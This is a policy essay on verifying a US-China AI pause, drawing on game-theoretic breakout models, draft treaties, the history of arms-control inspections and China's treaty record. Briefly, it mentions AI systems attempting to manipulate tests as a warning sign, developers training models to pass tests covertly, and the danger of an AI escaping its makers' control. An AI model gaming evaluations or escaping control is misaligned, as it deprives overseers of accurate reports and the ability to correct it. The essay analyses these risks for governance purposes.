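*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this deadline. A leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause, but the follower may secretly resume. If it does, it needs twelve months rather than six to catch the halted leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there are fewer of these left to gain as the gap closes.

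Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for an undetected breakout, and 1.0 if the other side detects the breakout and both return to racing. By the inequality above, the chance of detection must exceed (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%, to make cheating a bad bet. A regime that missed two violations out of three could therefore still meet the threshold. Governments may not find this reassuring, since at that threshold a rival who cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

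Inspectors also have less time to catch a secret project that starts later in the pause, because Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, and more compute lets the project finish sooner. To keep the same 32% chance of catching it in time, they have to work faster, which costs more. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the two countries will pay for monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a violation, but not for anything faster.

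| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Slowest monitoring that deters (average months to a finding) | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

The deal stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can support the deal for only 10.9 months.

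Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a reliable figure for planning a treaty. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, but in the same simulation, a follower that overtakes the leader during a three-year pause still loses the race to the next major milestone once the leader restarts. The more general result, that a pause becomes harder to police every month while chip stocks keep growing, seems more reliable. Freezing the stocks would prevent this, but it would also preserve America's sevenfold advantage in compute.

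Deterrence requires punishment as well as detection. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement. In the starting case above, if Washington punished only half the violations it found, a cheater would be no worse off than a state that complied, even if it were certain to be caught.

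In one case in Gan's model, punishment fails for a different reason. If a renewed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than restart. Its threat to restart isn't credible for the first six months of the pause, until safety research has made a race less dangerous, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating before then. Fear of AI makes cheating less attractive, but it can also make the threat of a renewed race unbelievable, so a treaty would need penalties that don't involve racing, such as cutting off trade.

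### When inspection becomes a threat

Gan counts monitoring as an expense, but what inspectors learn may hurt the host more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this danger is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. An inspection has to reveal enough to convince the other side that the host is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure the other side would also reveal too much, no agreement can work.

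In this theory, fear of cheating is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. If inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, the host could allow more of it until cheating was no longer worthwhile, even with imperfect monitoring. But the inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore whatever else it sees. Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worst when the weapon is small or resembles civilian equipment, when other secrets share the same site, and when the host is a closed state whose government runs the facilities.

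According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), the two properties of a technology that matter most are how easily an outsider can distinguish its military from its civilian uses and how deeply it is integrated into the army and the economy. General-purpose AI does badly on both. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes this but argues that a superintelligence project would be an exception, because it would need the largest data centres and the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it. States could reduce the danger further by keeping training clusters away from the chips their armed forces use.

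That argument is weaker than it was in January 2025. Reinforcement learning has made much of training resemble inference, so an inspector has to inspect more closely to tell a forbidden project from a commercial service. Separating military chips from the rest still seems like good advice, though armies would have to give up some convenient access to commercial data centres.

What an inspection exposes depends on what the inspector needs to check. A site's location is the least sensitive information, because satellites already find most of the largest sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and expects concerns about similar disclosures for chips to be manageable after some preparation. Letting inspectors inside reveals more. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is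 Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that an attack on one critical component could shut a data centre for months, and that many such components come mostly from China. A Chinese inspector could learn which components have no spares, which would be useful in a war.

China has its own reason to worry because it has fewer sites. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that combining monitoring with security is harder when nuclear forces are small. The same logic applies to compute, since a complete Chinese register could also serve as a short target list, whereas the United States could lose several sites and still have far more chips than China.

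The models and training methods are the most valuable secrets in a data centre, and the trusted clusters described earlier could protect them reasonably well. The plan in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would give up much of this protection. Its inspectors would work beside laboratory staff, question them and have access to research projects. They would catch a lot of cheating but would also learn how to build the models.

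The trade-off therefore looks mild for counting chips at commercial sites, and manageable for checking training runs if the trusted clusters work. It is severe for military data centres and for research. The kind of limit Amodei now puts first, a limit on recursive self-improvement, is mostly a rule about research.

### A draft treaty and its answer to "China always breaks its word"

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would allow severe intrusion for the sake of survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of superintelligence until someone can show how to do it safely. Existing models could stay in use. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the large run used as an example in earlier sections. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP and hand over the code so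 inspectors could check that the run used only methods on an approved list. Sixteen H100s would reach this lower threshold in about 18 days.

The parties would gather most existing AI chips into monitored data centres and track new ones through the factories with cameras and spot checks. They would also ban "Restricted Research", which means work that makes AI more capable, reduces the compute it needs, or undermines verification. Auditors would work inside companies that used to do such research, much as resident inspectors work at American nuclear plants.

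MIRI responds to the claim that China always breaks its word by saying that the treaty doesn't rely on trust. Verification would make a large covert project hard to hide, and enforcement would make it too dangerous to attempt. Penalties would start with sanctions and could escalate to destroying data centres. MIRI calls the result "verification at gunpoint". A government that could not prove its compliance would have to accept more intrusive checks or risk an attack.

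The author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape, though the number should fall as hidden chips wear out. Rodriguez and Cox's sympathetic summary of another proposal, Plan A, implies a similar figure. Under Plan A, the two countries would sign a deal in 2029 and later pause at the level of top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% of today's stock would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

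Even 10,000 hidden chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in three days, and 500,000 could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in two months. So the treaty could not stop a determined state from exceeding the training limit. It relies on the hope that a covert project of this size would still fall far short of superintelligence, and that in turn depends on preventing the development of better algorithms.

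MIRI is also least sure of this part of its plan. It has no workable definition of Restricted Research and has not settled on a way to verify the ban. Chip controls alone would not be enough, since early evidence suggests that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s supply. MIRI's fallback is to watch the people who matter most, perhaps 500 of them, which might cut progress to a third of its current rate. MIRI acknowledges that this is a gut estimate, and it assumes humans still do the research. Since then, Amodei has reported that AI is drastically speeding up the work on its own successors, which makes a watch list of 500 people look much less useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, sorted by whether they target covert projects, high-risk organisations, declared chips or the spread of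 knowledge, but these are still some way from being a tested system.

The reply to the China objection is also partly circular. MIRI expects governments to accept harsh inspections and threaten war because their leaders will believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Leaders who believed that would have little reason to cheat, but the objection concerns a Chinese leader who signs without believing it, or stops believing it five years later. Deterring that leader would require a credible threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons, and few American presidents seem likely to carry it out over an ambiguous power reading.

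### An offer and a threat

Salib and Goldstein's October essay, subtitled *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, starts from China's refusal to accept permanent second place. In the bargain it describes, the United States would threaten to throttle China's AI development, then give up the threat in return for China's agreement to slow down.

In the inequality, permanent second place means a low *R*. In the example above, deterring cheating requires a 63% chance of detection if compliance is worth nothing to China, but only 31% if it is worth 50. A better offer can therefore make up for weaker inspections. A threat raises *S* for a cheater and also makes refusing the deal less attractive, but it works only if China believes the pressure would stop once it complied. If Washington intends to keep every chip control in place whatever China does, it has already imposed most of the available punishment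 and has nothing to offer in return for compliance.

That is a problem for Amodei's position, which combines coordination on safety with permanent pressure on chips. Rhodium Group described American policy in December 2026 as a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls. Goldstein and Salib's bargain would need elements of both, because the United States would have to enforce the controls strictly enough to hurt China and also be willing to relax that enforcement.

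It isn't clear that the threat of losing American chips would hurt China enough. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that China is determined to build its own chip supply chain and began doing so long before the American controls. It also noted that Trump had agreed to sell China advanced chips, apparently without getting anything in return. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, from May 2026, quotes a Reuters report that Beijing had guided Chinese firms to hold back from American chips they had permission to buy. The chips give the United States little leverage if China doesn't want them or doesn't trust the supplier.

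Gan's results also suggest that restricting hardware would delay the follower only a little. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the flow of ideas from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. If the model is roughly right, tighter security at American laboratories would improve Washington's bargaining position more than another round of chip controls.

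A more serious difficulty with the offer is that China wants a route out of second place, but agreements between equals are harder to verify. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Deterring it from cheating takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither side would buy that much at the model's baseline cost. The concession might bring China into a deal, but it could also make the deal unenforceable unless monitoring had become much cheaper by then.

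If the United States slowed down alone, it might keep its lead without protecting Americans from an AI catastrophe. Some Americans doubt that a deal is necessary, and *America First* raises the question of whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone, on the grounds that only it can produce a frontier model. Gan's model gives this idea some support, because a leader that spends just under 1% of its compute on research can stay ahead indefinitely. But the follower keeps racing, with weaker safety research, and its models can cause a catastrophe too. If the leader moves at roughly that slow pace, the simulated chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world is 72%, compared with 80% if both race.

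Chinese suspicion may limit what any offer can achieve. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor recalls pointing out in Beijing that, even after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years to work towards cooperation on nuclear weapons. A Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but it suggests why China might suspect a trap in a bargain that Americans consider generous.

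### A pact without trust

Wagman would avoid bargaining over who leads in AI. She once chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, and her proposal resembles financial regulation more than arms control. The two governments would agree on a short list of catastrophes that neither wants, on early warning signs, and on specific development steps to slow or stop when those signs appear. They would not have to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI.

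Wagman's warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate tests, and sharp advances in biological or cyber capabilities. She would also count sudden jumps in chip use and practices that leave humans less able to see what the systems are doing. The aim is to slow development before a dangerous ability arrives. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She asks only that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance the rational choice, which is the same condition the inequality expresses.

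This seems more negotiable than a permanent speed limit, because neither side gives up anything until the warning signs appear. A surge in compute might be visible from outside, but only somebody inside the laboratory can see how much research the AI is doing or whether a model has tried to cheat on a test. A pact that doesn't rely on trust would therefore need a lot of access, which brings back the severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A developer under pressure could also secretly train its models to pass the tests, or falsify its research logs to overstate how much of the work humans did.

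Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more broadly to designs of this kind, arguing that a pact can make violations visible and still fail because one government doesn't want to stop or can't make its companies stop. Friedman was criticising Plan A, which he thinks imagines an alarmed American president who can rapidly compel companies and bind the country for a decade. He also thinks the plan overlooks how far AI could strengthen the Chinese Party-state at home. But Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can open the way to arms control.

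Wagman's brakes might also answer Goldstein and Salib's objection about second place, though in a way American hawks would dislike. A brake tied to capability stops the leader first. American companies would have to wait at the limit while Chinese companies could legally continue until they reached it too, so China would get parity without having to bargain for it. The two countries would then be in Gan's hardest case, an agreement between equals. If a secret head start of twelve months is decisive, such an agreement lasts about a year at the baseline monitoring cost, and if six months is enough, it can't start at all.

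## The record of past treaties and of China's conduct

The payoffs in those models are invented, but governments have bargained over real inspections since the 1950s, and some of them cheated.

### Three inspections or seven

Around 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect most underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviets offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the Americans suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew the offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again after the Cuban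 missile crisis, but no more than two or three a year.

Part of the remaining gap came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador had offered to accept two to four visits. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the ambassador had mentioned only eight to ten, already down from twelve to twenty. Khrushchev answered that he still thought inspection unnecessary and was accepting it only to get a deal. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but the two sides got no closer than that.

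A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union had 60 unexplained tremors a year and five of them were illegal tests. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 23% chance of visiting at least one of the five if they made three trips, and a 47% chance if they made seven. Real inspectors would do better, because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. Seismologists could estimate these chances but not decide which was enough, because that depended on how much Moscow would gain from a few secret tests and how much it feared exposure. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls each number of inspections a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print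 Volume VII*.

Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a way around the deadlock in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in Kamchatka and the Kuril Islands, where there was little for a spy to see. Over five years, he suggested, there could be 15 inspections for the whole country, with at most four in any year, and another 10 for the Kurils alone, with at most three in any year. Khrushchev could have said he had kept to three a year, while the Americans could have made up to seven in a single year.

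The negotiators instead left underground tests out of the treaty they signed in 1963, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The superpowers then carried out hundreds of underground tests over nearly three decades. An AI treaty could easily have a similar gap. If negotiators can't agree on how to verify limits on reinforcement learning, they will be tempted to leave it out, and developers would then put their effort there. Kaplan made much the same objection to a cap on perplexity.

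### Intrusive inspection and a treaty without any

A generation later, the same two governments let each other's inspectors in under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the details. The Soviet Union declared 133 sites and the United States 31, and inspectors visited all of them within 90 days to check the declarations. Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year, a limit that later fell to 15 and then 10. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Over 13 years the Americans made 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. An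 American ambassador, quoted by the Acronym Institute, called the inspection regime one of "unparalleled intrusiveness".

The Soviet government had refused more than three visits a year in 1963, but it accepted all this in 1987, mainly because its leadership had changed. The technology mattered less, though the missiles were well suited to inspection. They were large and had no civilian use, and the treaty banned them completely, so a single one in the wrong place was a violation. An AI treaty would probably permit most of what happens at the sites it covers, and it would cover many more of them. At the INF pace, a first visit to each of the 1,000 or so Chinese data centres that SemiAnalysis tracks would take nearly two years.

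Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned missile by the mid-2000s. The United States withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. Inspectors who visited only declared sites might have missed the new missile anyway, but the violation began after inspections ended, which suggests that they may have deterred cheating.

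The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. *The Aftermath*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, says American agencies could still judge from a distance that Russia was probably close to its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly. The report considers it implausible that inspectors from the United States, Russia or China will soon inspect sites on another's territory, and one contributor has proposed an agreement based on remote sensing alone. Remote sensing might work for silos and bombers, but much less well for chips.

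The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most alarming precedent. In 1972 Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides no inspectors. A year later it set up Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine company whose forty or so facilities served as cover for weapons work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, the company's former deputy director, writes that the secret programme involved almost every important Soviet institution, from the health ministry to the KGB.

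The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violations in January 1984, 11 years after Biopreparat was founded. The first senior insider to defect, the head of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, did so in October 1989, 16 years after the founding, and Alibek followed in 1992, according to the chronology in CISSM (2019). President Yeltsin admitted the programme in April 1992, 19 years after the founding. Evidence that took this long to emerge would be no use against a breakout time of twelve months.

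The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even Biopreparat's managers did not have the clearances to learn about the highest decisions, and that a 900-page history still could not establish whom the weapons were meant for. Interviews with AI engineers might have the same limit, because an engineer could describe a training run without knowing what the government wanted it for.

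The case shows that a large state can run a banned programme inside a legitimate industry for many years if outsiders have no right to inspect. It is not evidence that inspection fails against a determined cheat, because nobody was inspecting.

### What China has signed

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, so it may keep its arsenal and choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Its main duty is not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of magnets suitable for uranium centrifuges. After American protests, China promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were outside international inspection. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025)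 individually assesses the compliance of Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria with this treaty, but not China's.

**Chemical weapons.** China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since hosted several hundred international inspections, mostly of commercial plants and of munitions that Japan abandoned there in the Second World War. These inspections are the closest precedent in China's record for what an AI treaty would require, because the inspectors are foreign, the visits are routine and the plants have commercial secrets. The United States has complained about Chinese research, telling the convention's members in November 2024 that it was worried about China's interest in toxins and in drugs that could serve as weapons. A member that suspects another can demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of any site, but no country has done so.

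**Biological weapons.** China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The State Department believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it violated the convention for several years. China denies having had such a programme. It has never mentioned one in the voluntary annual declarations it has filed since 1989, nor the two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, that the United States has named. The department says it lacks the information to tell whether China got rid of the programme, and without inspectors it is hard to see how either side could prove its case.

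China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and neither has the United States. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reported that in February 2026 an American official accused China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The official said China had hidden the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. In rock, this can make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton explosion would register as one of 7.5 to 15 tons.

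The treaty organisation's sensors picked up two very small tremors that day, twelve seconds apart. But the network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and the organisation said it could not determine the cause from this data alone. Norwegian seismologists found one signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge. China called the accusation groundless. An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty allows one only once it is in force, which requires both countries to ratify it. A verifier of AI could easily end up in the same position, with good evidence that something happened at a site but no right to inspect it.

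American officials also complained in 2020 that China had been blocking the test-ban treaty organisation's access to data from monitoring stations on Chinese territory, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. When the report containing that charge came out, China replied that it remained committed to the test ban, according to Kimball (2020), *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. An AI treaty that relied on instruments in Chinese data centres would need to treat a break in the data as a violation in itself.

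**Commercial hacking.** In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Washington had been preparing sanctions, which probably helped bring about the agreement. FireEye, an American security firm, reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was violating the deal, and US prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies on behalf of Chinese intelligence. China denied the accusations. The deal had no means of verification and still allowed spying for national security, so an accuser had to prove both that a theft had occurred and that its purpose was commercial. A limit on what a laboratory may use its AI for would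 also require proof of purpose.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Between 1994 and 1999, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on how to guard and count nuclear material. Sandia National Laboratories ran a two-week workshop in Beijing in 1997 on protecting storage sites. The two sides then built a demonstration facility there. The Americans supplied cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system, and the Chinese supplied the building, the fences and instruments for detecting nuclear material. They also compiled a shared glossary, which was a sensible start because the two groups had hardly ever spoken to each other.

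Secrecy limited what each side would share. In 1996 Sandia proposed a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests by seismometer. The Chinese institute believed to run the main test site declined because it feared the results would let the Americans work out the size of China's earlier explosions. This is a small example of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The Americans had secrets to protect too, and never gave China even an obsolete version of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead.

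American politics ended the programme, and the exchanges never resumed. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs and said the exchanges had helped it do so. Academics who later examined the committee's evidence found much of it unsound. The government held Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, for about nine months on 59 charges and then dropped all but one. Politicians could attack a visit by Chinese engineers to an American AI laboratory at least as easily, whether or not the engineers stole anything.

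A parallel programme with Russia lasted until 2005 and went further, partly because the scientists already knew each other. In 2000 they demonstrated a device that measured the radiation from a sealed container and gave only yes-or-no answers to agreed questions, such as whether the container held weapons-grade plutonium. The device worked in the demonstration, but no treaty ever used it. The trusted clusters that engineers now propose for AI are based on the same idea.

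### China's refusal to negotiate its arsenal

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal, which *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates at about 600 warheads. That is under 40% of the number that New START allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy, and both countries have thousands more in reserve. On 16 October 2026 China's foreign ministry said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026).

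The day before, China's embassy in Washington had sounded more flexible, saying that consultations on arms control were possible if the United States created the right conditions and respected China's key interests (Sputnik, *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件*, 2026). Beijing seems willing to discuss nuclear weapons but not to accept a numerical limit on them.

The United States and China are already holding confidential discussions about China's nuclear arsenal and suspected tests, according to a newspaper report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October the Trump administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. If China agrees, we would learn more about its attitude to inspection from those visits than from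 anything it signed in the 1990s.

This record supports Salib's expectation that Beijing would refuse a freeze on chip stocks, at least until it had narrowed the gap. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to an equal cap on training runs, because nobody has offered China a warhead limit that would require the United States to cut its arsenal to China's size.

China has also shown that it will break off talks over unrelated disputes. In 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Russia similarly suspended its participation in New START over Ukraine. A nuclear treaty can survive a year without inspections because building missiles and warheads is slow and satellites can detect much of the work. If breaking out of an AI treaty took twelve months, a six-month halt in inspections over Taiwan would use up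 half the time inspectors had to detect it.

### China's reasons for distrusting the United States

American presidents withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which let members conduct observation flights over each other's territory, in 2020. The Iran deal is probably the most relevant here because China was a party to it and verification had worked. International inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments when Donald Trump pulled out and reimposed sanctions.

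Withdrawing openly under a treaty's exit clause is not cheating, and Russia was violating the INF Treaty when the United States left it. But a country that has slowed its AI programme falls just as far behind whether its rival cheats or withdraws. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, about as long as some estimates of the entire American lead over China in AI. An AI treaty would need a longer notice period, or a rule that the limits stay in force while a party is withdrawing.

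China also has a grievance about being falsely accused. In 1993 American intelligence agencies insisted that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks at sea the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors searched the cargo with American experts present and found no such ingredients. The United States did not apologise. Chinese officials have remembered this for thirty years, which is a reason to expect them to insist on penalties for wrong accusations.

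China has treated more recent charges with the same suspicion. Trump announced in October 2025 that America would resume nuclear testing. When the accusation about the 2020 explosion followed, China's disarmament ambassador called it "merely a pretext", Newsday reported. A Chinese contributor to the Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) argues that Washington complains that China refuses to talk but never took China's concerns seriously. Some Americans share part of the Chinese criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted the department in 2020 for accusing other states on little evidence while the American government was dismantling arms control.

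### Does China always cheat?

China stopped full-scale nuclear testing in 1996 after 45 explosions. The United States had carried out more than a thousand by then, so China gave up more future knowledge by stopping than the Americans did. The tests China is now accused of preparing would have a few per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. China lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants, and no public evidence shows that it has diverted chemicals from them to weapons.

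The opposite claim, that China complies when somebody inspects, fits the record better but has little evidence behind it. The serious accusations concern germ weapons, small nuclear tests and hacking, where inspectors have no access. China may cheat where nobody can look, or suspicions may persist there because nobody can resolve them. The inspections China has accepted are mostly of sites it declared itself. No foreign inspector has ever had the right to search China for something its leaders badly wanted to hide, so the record doesn't show how such a search would go.

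The Soviet case is a reason not to predict treaty compliance from national character. In 1988 and 1989 the Soviet government was crushing missiles in front of American inspectors, as one treaty required, while secretly running a biological weapons programme, Biopreparat. That programme broke a treaty that had no inspectors. If China behaved the same way, a verified agreement could still be worthwhile, even though sceptics would be right to distrust China's promises.

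### How AI differs from nuclear material

People who favour an AI treaty often compare chips to uranium. The comparison works for the chips but much less well for what they produce.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Models and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian demand | Large for reactor fuel, tiny for weapons-grade material | Enormous, for the same chips a violator would use | Enormous |
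| Amount needed for a violation | About 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's yardstick | Falls as algorithms improve | One copy |
| Can a cheater copy it? | No | Only with advanced factories | Yes, in hours or less |
| What gives it away | Radiation | Power use and heat | Very little |
| Can inspectors confirm its destruction? | Mostly | Yes | No |

Civilian use makes data centres harder to inspect than missile factories. The factory at Votkinsk assembled missiles for one customer, the Soviet military. A large data centre may serve thousands of companies and perhaps an intelligence agency, so inspectors would be working around the secrets of customers who have no part in the dispute. Daley places such data centres between missile silos, which outsiders can see and recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

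The slow pace of arms control may be the bigger problem. The INF parties amended their inspection procedures 16 times in 13 years, which was enough because the missiles hardly changed. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the methods later used in the test ban's monitoring system. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a FLOP limit chosen at the start of a twenty-year negotiation would be about a million times too high by the time it was signed. Daley wants joint technical tests in short cycles, starting before either government has fixed its position, and suggests they could begin unofficially.

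A violation involving an AI model is harder to undo than one involving a missile, because a model can be copied. The INF parties could remedy a breach by destroying the missile while the other side watched. If China or the United States trained a forbidden model, it could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. Inspectors could still limit the copy's use to some extent, because running a large model at scale takes many chips, and chip accounting covers those. But they would have to detect the violation before training ended to do much good, whereas an illegal missile found a year late can still be destroyed.

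Daley also points out that a missile count from 1988 reveals little more today than it did then. Records of how a data centre uses its chips, however, might reveal much more if a future AI system is used to compare them with power data, hiring and published research. The host therefore has to worry about analysis that nobody can yet perform. Daley proposes designing the monitoring system so that the host can check what it collected, kept and passed on, but he concedes that whether this would work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

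He thinks a more modest deal may be possible first, in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring of them, without limiting their size. A country would gain less by cheating than it would under a cap, because it could legally do the same run by declaring it. The deal appeals only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent, and Amodei's warnings about recursive self-improvement suggest that some of the people building these systems expect it to.

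## What Chinese leaders say they fear and want

China has let in foreign inspectors when a deal suited its leaders. Whether an AI deal would suit them depends on what they fear and what they hope to gain. Supporters of a limit expect the Chinese Communist Party to want one for its own reasons. They argue that a party that allows no organised rival is unlikely to accept an AI that nobody controls. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, China's minister of state security published an essay that helps test this idea.

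### Chen Yixin's six risks

The minister, Chen Yixin, runs China's intelligence service and secret police. His essay appeared in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and oversees AI services. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

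The table lists Chen's six risks in his order, following the Chinese text in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), a repost on a financial website. The last column gives a judgment about whether a training limit on both countries would help with each risk.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Would a mutual limit reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile groups spread rumours with deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts | Hardly, since existing models are good enough |
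| Cyberattacks | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber speed up the search for software flaws | Yes, if it held back stronger successors |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign products | Hardly |
| Technological monopoly | Leading countries restrict exports, dominate standards and keep their models closed | No, and it could lock in their lead |
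| Social governance | Algorithms are opaque, data can be poisoned, and laws lag behind | A little, by giving lawmakers time |
| Warfare | Algorithms improve intelligence and targeting, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Only if it covered military models |

A limit on training would clearly help against cyberattacks but do almost nothing for political security, which Chen puts first, because anyone can already download a model that writes convincing rumours. The six risks don't include the danger that makes Amodei want to slow down, which is that an AI might escape its makers' control.

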